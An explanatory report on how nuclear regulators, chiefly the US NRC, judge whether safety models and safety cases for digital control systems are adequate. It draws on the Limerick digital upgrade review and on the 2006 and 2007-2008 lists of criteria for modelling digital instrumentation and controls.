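# How regulators judge whether safety models and safety arguments for digital and AI systems are adequate

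## What regulators review and what an adequacy criterion is

A company that runs a nuclear plant or an air traffic control system usually needs a regulator's agreement before it changes equipment that protects the public. The regulator seldom tests the new equipment fully itself. Instead, the company submits a model of how the equipment can fail, or an argument that it is safe enough, and the regulator's staff decide whether they can rely on it. An adequacy criterion is a test that the model or argument must pass before the staff will rely on it. The term in nuclear documents is "acceptance criterion". Regulators have reviewed models and arguments this way for decades in nuclear power and aviation, but the practice is new for artificial intelligence.

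The Limerick Generating Station in Pennsylvania has two reactors with analog safety controls. In September 2022 its operator, Constellation Energy Generation, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for permission to replace several of these controls with a single computer-based system. The new system reads the plant's sensors and, if it detects a problem, shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling. It has four redundant channels. Along with the design, Constellation submitted a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), a table that lists each way a component can fail and how that affects the system.

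Limerick is the first operating US nuclear plant allowed to merge multiple analog safety systems into one digital system, according to NRC (2026). NRC's *Limerick Generating Station, Units 1 and 2* (2026) contains the approval, dated 2 January, and more than 200 pages of the staff's reasoning.

### How the review runs

The staff followed the steps in NRC's *Digital Instrumentation and Controls Licensing Process* (2018). Before applying, the company meets the staff to discuss the design and any likely problems. Once the application arrives, the staff do an acceptance review, in which they check only whether it contains enough information for them to start work. They accepted Limerick's application in December 2022 with parts still missing, along with a schedule for the rest, as NRC's executive director for operations reported to the commissioners (Dorman (2023), in *Annual Update on Activities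 to Modernize the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Digital*).

The staff then start drafting their evaluation, mark the gaps, and send the company formal requests to fill them. Each request should connect clearly to the safety decision. The staff can also audit papers at the company's or the vendor's offices, but they may base the decision only on what the company formally submits. Constellation's application eventually had thirty supplementary letters, the last from October 2025. Late information from the company had already pushed the target date from March to October 2024, and the review ran more than a year past the new date.

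The staff judge all this against criteria, many of which at Limerick came from IEEE 603, a 1991 engineering standard for reactor safety systems that federal regulations make binding. They then write a safety evaluation and approve or refuse the request, sometimes with conditions. Constellation, for example, must still finish earthquake, environmental and electromagnetic testing of critical hardware before a reactor restarts with the new system.

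Limerick went through a version of the process in which the staff can decide before the vendor has built and factory-tested the system, so the quality of the documents matters a great deal. The guidance allows an early decision when the design uses a computer platform that NRC has already approved.

### Complete, adequate, safe

Reviewers have to decide whether the document is complete, whether the model or argument in it is good enough to rely on, and whether the system is safe. People often treat these as one question.

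Completeness is the easiest to check. Constellation supplied a table that listed each clause of the 1991 standard and the section that dealt with it. NRC staff built their own version and added a column showing where they had assessed each clause. Without that column, the table would show only that the company had written something about every clause. This report uses "checklist reading" to mean treating a criterion as met because the item is present, without judging its quality.

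An analysis can be correct and still be inadequate for the decision it supports. Constellation concluded from its failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) that no single failure would defeat more than one of the four channels. The staff accepted this conclusion but noted that the analysis "does not address software failures". The rows in the FMEA table were sound, but they couldn't support the whole decision, so the staff used separate analyses for the software.

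The safety question is about the plant. NRC's final finding was that there is "reasonable assurance" that operating Limerick with the new system will not endanger the public. A good model doesn't guarantee that finding, since a good model of an unsafe system will show that it is unsafe. A safe system can also fail its review for lack of evidence. *The Practicalities of Goal-Based Safety Regulation* (Penny, Eaton and colleagues, 2001) describes rules that Britain's Civil Aviation Authority was drafting for air traffic software, which would require explicit evidence that the risks are tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable.

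### How one missing dependency can ruin a model

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate how likely accidents are from combinations of component failures and human errors. A PRA usually combines event trees and fault trees. An event tree traces what could happen after a problem such as a pipe break, depending on whether the reactor shuts down and whether cooling starts. A fault tree shows how one of those safeguards could fail. It starts from the failure and works down, through AND and OR connectors, to the equipment faults and operator actions that could cause it. The analyst stops at the level where failure-rate data exist, according to the NRC's *Fault tree* definition. A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the single component up to the system.

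Suppose a controller has two redundant channels. Either can shut the reactor down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. The controller fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. If the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the probability is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now suppose that both channels run the same program, and that one in ten of each channel's failures comes from a fault in that program. Each channel still fails once in 1,000 demands, so tests of one channel at a time would look the same as before. But once in 10,000 demands the fault disables both channels together. The other failures, about 9 in 10,000 for each channel, remain independent. The total is

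1/10,000 + (9/10,000)² ≈ 1.008/10,000,

or about one in 9,900. The controller is roughly a hundred times less reliable than the first calculation suggested.

The omission also distorts decisions about the design. The table adds a third channel that runs the same program.

| Share of each channel's failures due to the common program | Both of two channels fail | All of three channels fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
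| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |

An engineer who relied on the top row would buy the third channel and expect the failure probability to fall a thousandfold. In the bottom row, which includes the common program, the third channel reduces it by less than 1 percent. A model that leaves out the common program is useless for this decision, even if its hardware figures are accurate.

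A common cause failure is the failure of several redundant parts for one shared reason. A fault tree can include it by adding one branch, so that the controller fails if both channels fail separately OR the common program fails. An FMEA that goes through the hardware one component at a time has no natural row for it. Each row about a failed channel correctly ends with the other channel taking over.

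*Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, by O'Connor and Mosleh, reports that engineers in many industries now routinely model common cause failure. One of the most widely used methods relies on an empirical ratio of shared to independent failures, and the NRC maintains a database to support it. The method works for equipment with a long operating record. A program written for one plant lacks such a record, so the "one in ten" in the example would be close to a guess.

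Constellation analyzed a shared software fault at Limerick without such a guess. It assumed a software failure that removed all the new system's automatic protection, then simulated the plant's design accidents to see whether other equipment and the operators could cope. The acceptance criteria were limits on the outcome. In an accident, for example, the release of radiation had to stay within the site's dose guidelines, and the containment had to hold. For the milder disturbances expected during a plant's life, the limit was a tenth of those doses.

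Part of the answer was a backup system on a different computer platform. But the backup and the main system send their commands to pumps and valves through the same interface modules. A common fault in those modules would block commands from both, so NRC staff evaluated that possibility separately.

Assuming the failure will happen removes the need to estimate its probability, but it can require expensive backup equipment for a fault that may be very rare. Dorman reported that the commissioners agreed in May 2023 that applicants could also use risk-informed approaches to justify how much backup they need. This makes the quality of the probability models more important.

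### Why software is harder to model than a pump

Pumps wear out, and because many similar pumps have been running for years, engineers can count how often they fail to start, stop running or leak. Software faults come from the design rather than from wear. They are present from the first day but have no effect until the plant produces the inputs that trigger them, so the failure rate depends partly on how often those inputs occur. Redundancy helps much less than it does with pumps because exact copies of a program contain the same fault. NRC's guidance on common cause failure in digital systems uses the term "latent design defects" for such faults.

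The ways a program can fail are also poorly defined. It can fail to act when it should, act late, act on only part of the plant, display false readings to the operators, or start equipment that nobody called for. Constellation analysed ten unwanted actuations of this last kind, among them emergency cooling starting for no reason. Its analysis depends heavily on the assumption that each fault would stay within one segment of the system, meaning a group of functions with its own processors. NRC staff accepted the segments as a barrier. Penny and colleagues pointed out that it is easy to add functions to software but difficult to keep them independent of one another, so their rules required developers to show that functions with no safety role could not interfere with those that had one.

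Penny and colleagues say that testing can give convincing evidence of at most about 100,000 hours between failures, or a little over eleven years. Many safety functions must fail less often than that. Some hazards arise even when every component does what its designers specified, because the combination is dangerous. NRC staff have been studying a newer method of hazard analysis that looks for such cases, since they expect applicants to use it more.

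### Arguments as well as models

When numerical evidence is not enough to show that a system is safe, a developer can still make a safety case. This is an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed this format for the most capable AI models and described a three-stage process in which the developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a decision-maker uses it. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and uses it. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly otherwise.

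The parts are claim, argument and evidence. For the two-channel controller, one claim might be that the program shuts the reactor down whenever pressure passes a set limit. The evidence might be test results. The argument is the set of reasons those results support the claim, for example that the tests covered the conditions that matter and that the engineers ran them on the version the plant will install. A reviewer can accept every test result and still reject the argument, for instance if the vendor changed the program after the tests.

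Penny and colleagues divided evidence into direct and backing evidence. Test results are direct evidence, while proof that the test equipment worked properly is backing evidence because it gives a reason to trust the results. For the most serious risks, they also expected a second, independent argument in case the first had missed something.

Test reports alone are therefore not a safety case, and neither is a list of good practices that the developer followed, as Buhl and colleagues stress. They also report the main objection to safety cases, which is that an adequate one is so hard to write and review that the format can produce false confidence. An official British review made a similar complaint in 2009, after the crash of a Nimrod military aircraft. Most practitioners think safety cases work, but there is little empirical evidence either way.

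### Rules, goals and criteria

A regulator can write its requirements in several ways, including as prescriptive rules or as goals. Penny and colleagues used the example of a cliff. A prescriptive rule requires the owner to put a one-metre rail along the edge, while a goal-based rule requires the owner to prevent people from falling over and lets the owner choose how. For the two-channel controller, a prescriptive rule might require two different programs written by two different teams. A goal might be that the controller fails no more than once in 100,000 demands.

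Penny and colleagues favoured rules that set goals over rules that prescribe methods. Prescriptive rules are based on past experience, so they become outdated when technology changes and can stop a company from using better methods. They also shift responsibility away from the owner. If a rule requires a one-metre rail and someone still falls after the owner installs it, the blame falls on whoever chose that height.

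When a rule sets a goal, somebody has to decide when the evidence is enough. The British rules graded the expected evidence on a scale from one to five, mainly by how dangerous a failure would be. The drafters also believed that a project with a new design, inexperienced contractors and a long chain of subcontractors deserved closer scrutiny, but they left this out of the published text because they could not find an acceptable way to write it down.

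Adequacy criteria help with that decision by describing what a good model or argument contains, without prescribing a method. For the controller, one criterion would be that the model must include every failure the two channels can share. The applicant may use a fault tree or another method, but a model containing only the first calculation would not pass. Actual regulations often mix the types. At Limerick, the applicant had to show that radiation stayed below a limit, "calculated using realistic or conservative assumptions". The limit is a test of the plant, and the requirement about assumptions is an adequacy criterion for the calculation.

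Criteria of this kind can be very loose. NRC guidance calls for a review "of sufficient detail" for the reviewer to conclude that the change complies with the regulations, which is very little help to a reviewer who is unsure how much detail to ask for. A further difficulty with digital systems was that engineers did not yet agree on how to model them when Aldemir, Miller and colleagues (2006) drew up acceptance criteria for such models in *Current State of Reliability Modeling Methodologies for Digital Systems*.

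## 2006: Eleven requirements for models of digital control systems

Aldemir and colleagues' criteria go back to NRC's *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), a policy that committed the agency to wider use of PRA, as far as the state of the art in methods and data allowed. PRA also had to complement the agency's deterministic reviews, in which staff check a plant against fixed rules and a fixed list of accidents without estimating how likely the accidents are. The NRC had not revised this policy by 2021, according to its Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC’s PRA Policy Statement* (2021).

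For digital controls, neither the methods nor the data were ready. The NRC's outside advisers asked for a study in 1994, and the result was the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997). Its committee saw three options for an analyst whose plant contains software. The analyst can estimate a failure probability from tests and the best available data, assume that the software either never fails or always fails, or give up on PRA for nuclear plants, which the committee thought impractical. Many analysts who were reluctant to put a number on software simply left it out of the fault tree, which amounts to assuming that it never fails. (Constellation's later analysis at Limerick made the opposite assumption.)

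The committee preferred an uncertain estimate of failure probability to none. It recommended that the NRC require PRAs to cover software failure and develop methods for estimating the failure probabilities of digital systems. The methods were to include acceptance criteria and limits on their use.

Some software engineers rejected the idea of a software failure rate. They argued that a program that starts from the same internal state and receives the same inputs always does the same thing, so it either works or it doesn't. The usual reply is that the inputs are random, and the program fails when plant conditions reach a region where it gives wrong answers. The committee concluded that assigning probabilities to software failure is not substantially different from assigning them to many other rare events. One member, the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson, recorded a dissent from that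 conclusion, but not from the committee's view that including software failures in a PRA is better than ignoring them.

Nine years later the NRC still reviewed digital safety systems deterministically, and its staff would not accept a numerical reliability goal as the only evidence that a safety computer was reliable enough. Plant owners wanted to use risk arguments as an alternative route to approval. NRC staff said in June 2006 that the agency did not yet know enough to support this, according to the minutes in the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Meeting of the ACRS Subcommittee on Digital Instrumentation & Control Systems* (2006). Four months earlier, Aldemir and colleagues at Ohio State University, working under contract to the NRC, had published their criteria for models of digital control systems. The report's foreword calls the criteria "proposed" and "preliminary",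 and contractor reports of this kind are not binding.

### What a list of broken parts leaves out

Aldemir and colleagues based their criteria on two kinds of interaction. A Type I interaction is between the control system and the physical process it controls, such as the heating or pressurisation of a reactor. A Type II interaction is between parts of the control system, for example when two controllers exchange messages or two tasks compete for one processor.

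They showed how Type II interactions get into a plant by converting a simple water tank to digital control in stages. In the original tank, a float opens and closes the inlet valve. An operator opens the drain with a lever, and gravity closes it. Only the water connects the two mechanisms. One contractor then replaces the float's linkage with a microprocessor, and another, who knows nothing of the first project, does the same for the drain. Someone later adds a third controller to coordinate the other two, so that the tank stops wasting water by filling and draining at once. Each step is sensible, but a fault in the third controller can now disrupt both valves. The controllers also treat a valve as closed once they have sent the command to close it. A position sensor would fix that, but the sensor could also fail.

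Their example of setpoint drift covers both kinds of interaction. A setpoint is the level at which a controller acts, and it drifts when it shifts away from its intended value. The example, from a 1989 paper by Aldemir, is a tank whose controller adds water when the level is too low and drains water when the level is too high. The question is how often the tank overflows.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the tank overflows at 10 metres, the controller should stop filling at 8, and only one upward drift in twenty exceeds 2 metres. An upward drift of half a metre is harmless, but a drift of 3 metres makes the tank overflow. A fault tree with a single event called "setpoint drifts high", leading straight to overflow, treats all twenty drifts as overflows and overstates the overflow probability by a factor of 20. An analyst could give large drifts their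 own event in the tree, but would then need to know how large a drift must be to cause an overflow. That depends on how fast water leaves the tank (Type I) and on the controller's other settings (Type II).

The 1989 calculations produced a gap of the same size for one combination of settings. The conventional model's long-run overflow probability was 20 times that of a dynamic model, which follows the system through time. For other combinations, the two models roughly agreed. The results barely changed when Aldemir altered the assumed distribution of drift sizes.

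Timing matters in a reactor too. Aldemir and colleagues described a boiling water reactor with a small pipe break, where a spray system maintains the water level and a relief valve limits the pressure. If the relief valve sticks closed, either the pressure reaches its upper limit first or the water reaches its lower limit first, depending on the water level when the valve sticks. A fault tree can show that the valve stuck, but not the water level at the time.

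At the June 2006 meeting, members of the NRC Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards and their consultants questioned how much of this was specific to digital controls. George Apostolakis, who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether the details of a failure matter as long as the analyst has captured both outcomes. John Bickel, a consultant, pointed out that the phenomenon isn't unique to digital systems. Aldemir and Steven Arndt, the NRC's project manager, answered that dynamic modelling makes the most difference to the numerical results. I think this claim is better supported than the broader one that fault trees cannot represent digital systems.

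### How far an ordinary fault tree can go

In every comparison that Aldemir and colleagues found, the conventional combination of event and fault trees overestimated how often the system would fail. In the reactor example, it overestimated the probability of low water by a factor of two and of low pressure by a factor of three. Its figures for high water and high pressure were close to those of the dynamic model. For the tank, the conclusions give the overestimate as "an order of magnitude", although the worst case was the factor of 20.

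Part of the reason is that a conventional tree treats the effects of a fault as instantaneous, but a tank takes time to fill, and the outcome can change while it fills.

Trees that overestimate some risks can also miss dependencies between failures, because they omit some of the ways a failure comes about. A regulator might accept a model that always overestimates risk, since any system that passes is safer than the model indicates, but overestimating the risk of accidents in the tree doesn't make up for accidents left out of it. The trees can also misjudge which components contribute most to the risk, in which case the owner spends money on the wrong part.

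The evidence for this is thin. Aldemir and colleagues found no study comparing the two approaches on a digital control system in a nuclear plant, so they extrapolated from a few studies of other systems that change over time. The factors of two, three and 20 all come from earlier papers that Aldemir wrote or co-wrote.

Aldemir and colleagues thought that conventional fault trees may give satisfactory results for a digital system if the process it controls has only one way to fail and no long delay between fault and failure. The system must also have no memory, no tasks competing for its resources and no need to anticipate what the plant will do next. Taken literally, the condition about memory rules out every system with a microprocessor, since they explain that microprocessors rely on circuits with memory. Yet they also say that a fault tree is often good enough for a digital system that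 only collects data. Failing one of the conditions is therefore better treated as a warning that a fault tree may be inadequate than as a reason to reject it.

The NRC was funding a parallel project on conventional methods at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which produced its own, longer list of criteria. In *Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods for Digital Systems*, the Brookhaven team (Chu, Martinez-Guridi and colleagues, 2008) still found no consensus on how to quantify the reliability of digital systems.

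### The requirements

Aldemir and colleagues wrote eleven requirements for a model of a digital control system, then set out seven minimum criteria for accepting one. Several of the eleven follow a 1983 list by Iannino, Musa and Okumoto for comparing models of software reliability. Others come from a 2001 paper that Arndt co-wrote on what a PRA needs from a digital system model.

| The model must | Place in the seven minimum criteria |
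| --- | --- |
| Predict failures well, both those already encountered and future ones | Kept; the model also cannot rest purely on past experience |
| Account for the relevant features of the system | Dropped |
| Make valid and plausible assumptions | Kept; the analyst must also identify what happens if an assumption is wrong |
| Represent dependencies between failures accurately in its numbers | Replaced by a requirement to account for Type I and Type II interactions |
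| Be reasonably easy to learn and to build | Dropped |
| Use data that are credible to "a significant portion of the technical community" | Kept |
| Distinguish a state that fails one safety check from a state that fails several | Kept |
| Distinguish faults that stop a function from intermittent faults | Kept |
| Give users the results they need, including combinations of faults that cause failure, probabilities and uncertainties | Only the uncertainties kept |
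| Cover the digital part of an accident in enough detail for analysts to work through the rest of the plant's part | Dropped |
| Work without continuous or highly time-dependent information about the plant | Dropped |

The requirement about safety checks follows from how event trees work. Each check that a digital system fails changes one branching point in the tree, so a model that treats one failed check the same as several will follow the wrong branches. Intermittent faults need separate treatment for a similar reason. They may affect only one or a few branching points, whereas the loss of a whole function may need to be treated as a common cause failure.

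Most of the dropped requirements concern practicality. Existing plant models are built from event trees and fault trees, which contain almost no information about timing. A dynamic model that needs the exact water level at every moment cannot get it from them. So a model could satisfy all seven minimum criteria and still be very hard to connect to the PRA it was supposed to improve.

### How thirteen methods scored

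Aldemir and colleagues rated thirteen kinds of method against the eleven requirements. For each requirement, they judged that a method fulfilled it, did not fulfil it or needed further study. They did not rate conventional fault trees separately.

The dynamic flowgraph methodology ranked first. It divides each quantity, such as a water level, into a few ranges and uses decision tables to trace which combinations lead to failure. Dynamic event trees and Markov models tied for second. A dynamic event tree splits a simulation of the plant into branches wherever equipment might work or fail, so the number of branches grows exponentially. A Markov model lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them.

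No method met every requirement. Methods based on software testing or on measurements of the development process fit easily into a PRA, but they cover only the software. A model that had worked for the space shuttle's software needed failure data that nuclear plants did not have.

The ranking gives every requirement the same weight, but the last column below counts only the marks that correspond to the seven minimum criteria. The mark for dependencies stands in for Type I and Type II interactions, and the mark for useful results stands in for uncertainties.

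| Method | Fulfilled, of eleven | Not fulfilled | Needs study | Fulfilled, of the seven minimum criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynamic flowgraph | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Dynamic event trees | 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Markov models | 6 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

Markov models do better than the flowgraph method on the minimum criteria. They lost marks on the full list because they are hard to learn and need detailed information about timing, but the minimum criteria cover neither problem. It is unclear whether the flowgraph method meets the most important criterion, because it works with coarse changes such as "small" and "large", and the tank and reactor examples show that exact magnitudes can decide the outcome. Aldemir and colleagues acknowledged this doubt and still ranked the method first.

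They acknowledged that their marking was subjective and based on whatever examples the literature contained, so "needs further study" may only mean that few people had published on a method. The main weakness was the lack of a benchmark, meaning a common test system with operating data. They proposed to define two benchmark systems and run the flowgraph and Markov methods on both.

### What would count as passing

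The criteria differ greatly in how easily a reviewer could apply them. A reviewer can inspect a model to see whether it separates intermittent faults from lost functions and whether it reports uncertainties. However, a reviewer may treat the uncertainty criterion as a box to tick, even though an analyst can attach an uncertainty range to a figure that has no basis. Three of the phrases in the criteria are much harder to apply.

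One requirement is that a model predict future failures "well", but Aldemir and colleagues gave no threshold. They did explain that this excludes a model fitted only to past operation, such as a neural network trained on plant records, because it may go wrong on event sequences outside those records. A reviewer can reject a model on those grounds, but has no comparable way to confirm that another model predicts well.

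Testing doesn't help much. If a program has failure probability *p* on each demand, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Reducing that chance below 5 percent takes about 3/*p* tests, so showing with 95 percent confidence that a program fails less than once in 100,000 demands takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also resemble real plant conditions, and the National Research Council noted that a failed test leads to a correction, after which testing starts again. The result applies only to one version of one program. Finding out whether a model predicts well would require comparing its predictions with the later record of many systems.

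Nobody had done this, but the flowgraph method, dynamic event trees and Markov models were all marked as meeting the requirement on prediction. The marks therefore seem to have meant only that a method could represent failures that hadn't happened yet, which is a much weaker property.

The phrase "relevant features" has a similar problem, because an analyst often needs a model to find out which features are relevant. Aldemir and colleagues offered one concrete rule, that a model should be detailed enough to show how the design meets existing regulations, such as the IEEE 603 requirement that redundant channels be independent. A reviewer could apply that rule, but it covers only features that regulators have already thought of.

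The phrase leaves open whether a model must cover computer security. In 2003 a computer worm got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall, and disabled a safety monitoring system for almost five hours. Aldemir and colleagues cited the incident as proof that a full account of digital risk must address security, but excluded it from their study. None of the eleven requirements mentions security, so an applicant could leave it out of a model and argue that the remaining features were the relevant ones.

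### Credible data

The only requirement that no method had been shown to meet was that data be credible to "a significant portion of the technical community." It is also the vaguest, because it doesn't specify which community counts, and PRA specialists and software engineers disagreed about whether software failure rates exist. "A significant portion" need not be a majority, so if 40 percent of experts trusted a set of data and 60 percent did not, both the applicant and an objector could claim the support of a significant portion.

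The requirement does at least make the reviewer look at where the numbers come from, which can reveal disputes over method, as the June 2006 meeting shows. The project team was producing some of its failure data by fault injection, deliberately introducing faults into a system and observing the response. Apostolakis objected to the way the team estimated the probability that no faults remain when testing has found none. He said the method was inconsistent with current PRA practice and the paper cited for it did not support it. Carl Elks, a researcher on the project, defended the method as an established way to bound reliability, which Apostolakis also disputed. Apostolakis then asked what the transition rates in the Markov model meant and whether they could apply to software. Arndt replied that in theory they could, but Apostolakis remained doubtful, according to the NRC Advisory Committee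 on Reactor Safeguards.

Aldemir and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that the dispute over data would end soon. In the meantime, they advised varying the data to see how much the results change. If a design stays acceptable across every plausible failure rate, the regulator doesn't need to know the true one. If it is acceptable at some plausible rates but not others, the analysis has at least shown that the decision depends on a number nobody can defend. This advice is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with a minimum criterion that requires credible data and, read strictly, would have ruled out every method available in 2006.

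In a follow-up study, *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, Aldemir, Stovsky and colleagues (2007) defined a benchmark based on a working plant's feedwater controller and built both flowgraph and Markov models of it. They concluded that better software and more computing power might solve most of the remaining problems, but that the acceptability of the failure data was still an obstacle and the hardest to address. They also argued that the models could help identify important sequences of events even without agreed data. A designer could therefore find such a model useful before a regulator could rely on its probabilities.

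Twenty years after the criteria appeared, the data are better but still insufficient. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, 2026), a study for the NRC, draws on two collections of US operating experience. Among 1,580 reports of safety-significant events from 2016 to 2023, 43 involved digital controls, 23 related to hardware and 20 to software. A broader industry database yielded 636 possible digital failures from 1997 to 2023. The cause was unknown in 88.5 percent of the hardware-related failures and 61.2 percent of the software-related ones.

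The databases also do not consistently record how many devices of each type were in service, how long they ran or how often they had to operate. Without those figures, analysts cannot calculate failure rates from failure counts. Liu and colleagues concluded that the records can help analysts decide which failures to include in a model, but that routine estimates like those engineers make for pumps and valves will require better records.

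## 2007 to 2008: Forty-eight criteria and the objection that some were vague

The longer list came from Brookhaven National Laboratory. In October 2006 the NRC told the team there to focus on what existing methods could and could not do with digital systems, while Aldemir and colleagues continued working on dynamic models. The team needed to define a good model before choosing methods to test, and by the spring of 2007 it had written 48 criteria for one.

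Alan Kuritzky, the NRC's project manager, presented the criteria on 18 April 2007 to the subcommittee that had questioned Aldemir the year before. According to the transcript, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Subcommittee on Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2007), he thought they mattered most as possible acceptance guidelines for later regulatory use. Arndt, also of the NRC, said such lists had grown as the staff learned what to ask for. A paper he had co-written about three years earlier required only that a model include all the important failure modes, or be able to capture failures that had already happened. The eleven requirements of 2006 came next, and then Brookhaven's list, which named particular kinds of failure.

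The 48 criteria fell into eight categories: level of detail, identification of failure modes, software failures, dependencies, human errors, ease of integration with a plant's PRA, data, and documentation. Many were narrow. One covered communication, voting and synchronisation between processors, because a fault in any of these can make several parts fail together. Another was whether the data came from the same application and operating environment as the modelled system.

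The list changed over the following year, and the final version in Chu and colleagues has 52 entries. The table gives five of them in their final wording. Some require far more of a reviewer than others.

| Final wording | What the reviewer has to find out |
| --- | --- |
| "The sources of raw data are provided." | Whether the document names its sources |
| "Human errors during upgrade of hardware and software are included." | Whether the model contains such errors, and whether they are the likely ones |
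| "Software failures are accounted for in the probabilistic model." | Whether one guessed number is enough to count |
| "The probabilistic model addresses Type I and Type II interactions." | What "addresses" means, when experts disagree about whether a PRA needs these interactions at all |
| The level of detail "captures the design features affecting the system's reliability" | Which features those are |

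The first row could be treated as a checklist item, but a reviewer can at least decide within a minute whether it is met. Under three other entries, the possible spread of a failure between systems, between channels or within a channel must be "addressed, and modeled as applicable". An applicant could answer all three by stating in one sentence that they do not apply, and the reviewer would then have to work out whether that was true.

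### Six models and a yes-or-no test

Brookhaven tried the 48 criteria on six existing models. Three used fault trees: the vendors' PRAs for two new reactor designs, the AP1000 and the ESBWR, and a model of the system that starts emergency equipment at a Korean plant. The rest were a simplified calculation for a Japanese reactor, a Markov model of a computer platform called Tricon, and an example of a method that the Norwegian oil industry uses. The team judged each criterion as either met or not met and gave every criterion equal weight.

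The best of the six models met 16 of the 48 criteria. Two or more models met 18 of the criteria, only one model met another nine, and no model met the remaining 21. An analyst who could combine the best parts of all six would have met 27 criteria, just over half.

Kuritzky treated these results as a measure of the state of the art. He stressed that Brookhaven had not judged whether the models were good enough for their developers' purposes. A "no" also does not always mean that the analyst neglected something. Much of the failure data belonged to manufacturers, and the AP1000 and ESBWR documents did not explain where their numbers came from. A licensing reviewer can send the company a formal request for the missing basis, but Brookhaven had to assess the models using the material it could obtain.

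Some weaknesses appeared in nearly all the models. Brookhaven found almost no sign that the analysts had searched systematically for the ways a digital system can fail. Some models left out communication networks, voting and synchronisation. Most included software failures, but there was little evidence for the numbers assigned to them. Only the AP1000 model dealt reasonably well with uncertainty in its data.

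The three fault-tree models met the most criteria. Committee member Said Abdel-Khalik asked how much this was due to the team's familiarity with such models. Kuritzky acknowledged that the people who wrote the criteria knew fault trees best, and that everyone involved wanted something they could fit into a plant's PRA. "I'm sure there was some bias," he said, though he did not want to speak for Brookhaven. Gerardo Martinez-Guridi of Brookhaven agreed that there was potential for bias and said the team had tried to be impartial. Kuritzky also said that the marking had involved a lot of subjective judgement.

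Part of the fault trees' advantage was fair, since they are easier to connect to an existing plant's PRA. But the same team wrote the criteria and scored the models, so the trial can't show how much of the advantage was deserved and how much reflected the team's own preferences. Having a second team score the same six models would have given some idea.

Sergio Guarro, a consultant to the subcommittee, objected to the comparison itself. A digital system contains hardware, software that manages the computer's timing and memory, and software that does the job the plant needs. Some methods deal with only one of these. NASA work he had been involved in, for example, concentrated on software and left the hardware to other studies. If Brookhaven judged such a method by criteria for a whole digital system, the method would fail on things nobody had tried to do with it. Guarro suggested recording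 "untested" for those criteria, and perhaps splitting the criteria by part of the system.

Kuritzky answered that the results already contained many "N/A" entries, meaning not applicable or not available. But a count of criteria met does not show these entries. Suppose one model meets 16 criteria, fails 12 and has 20 that do not apply, while another meets 16 and fails 32. Both score 16 of 48, but the first meets 57 percent of the criteria that apply to it and the second meets 33 percent. Combining "not applicable" with "not available" is also a problem, because a regulator can ignore a criterion that does not apply but should be worried about missing evidence.

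### Two models with the same score

An unweighted count can also give a sound model and a misleading one the same score. Suppose two analysts model the same shutdown controller, and each model meets 16 of the 48 criteria. Fifteen of these are the same for both models, but Model A's sixteenth is a systematic search for failure modes, while Model B's is a statement of where its failure data came from.

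If the controller's processor stops, a watchdog timer detects the loss of its regular signal and brings in a backup. Chu and colleagues point out that the timer does not detect a processor that still sends the signal while producing wrong values.

Say the processor stops on one demand in 1,000, and the timer catches 99 of every 100 stops. That leaves a failure on one demand in 100,000. Say it sends wrong values on one demand in 10,000, and the timer catches none of these. Model A's search finds both failure modes, so its total is

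1/100,000 + 1/10,000 = 11/100,000,

or about one in 9,100. Model B's analyst thought only of a processor that stops, so Model B puts the failure probability at one in 100,000. It makes the controller look eleven times safer than Model A does, and the two have the same score.

Checking Model B line by line would not help much, because the problem is that it omits a failure. The model correctly credits the timer only with catching stops, and it may give a careful uncertainty range for every failure it contains. Criteria about how well an analyst has treated each failure cannot make up for a poor list of failures.

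Abdel-Khalik asked whether the lack of systematic searching was the fault of the analysts or of their methods. Kuritzky was worried that two analysts examining the same system would produce different lists of failure modes, and that a less thorough one could get a lower failure probability by leaving some out. He wanted a systematic method to "level the playing field". Martinez-Guridi added that a valve either opens or closes, whereas a digital system passes dozens or hundreds of signals between its parts, so even a very knowledgeable analyst could not list its failure modes from memory.

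Weights would solve only part of the problem. If the systematic search counted for five points, Model A would lead by 20 to 16, but Model B could tie by meeting four more easy criteria. Making the search a minimum requirement would prevent easy criteria from making up for its absence. Apostolakis, the subcommittee's chairman, came close to proposing minimum requirements when he called four of the eight categories essential: failure modes, software failures, dependencies and human errors. Kuritzky agreed that these were the core of the subject, but said that for the moment the staff believed all the criteria were essential. If every criterion had literally been essential, all six models would have failed by a wide margin. Kuritzky expected the staff to revisit weights before using the list in guidance.

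This matters because of what the final list covers. Of its 52 entries, 22 concern dependencies, 11 concern data, four concern the identification of failure modes, and one concerns the level of detail. A model could therefore miss every entry on failure modes and level of detail and still meet the other 47.

### The meeting of April 2008

Six outside experts reviewed the criteria at Brookhaven in May 2007, and the NRC later collected comments from its own offices, industry and the public. When the subcommittee met again on 17 April 2008, the list had grown to 52 entries in nine categories, including a new one for uncertainty. The draft report had also compared four existing applications against the list, but the staff removed this comparison after arguments about whether it was appropriate to hold them to criteria unrelated to their original purpose. Guarro had made a similar complaint a year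 earlier.

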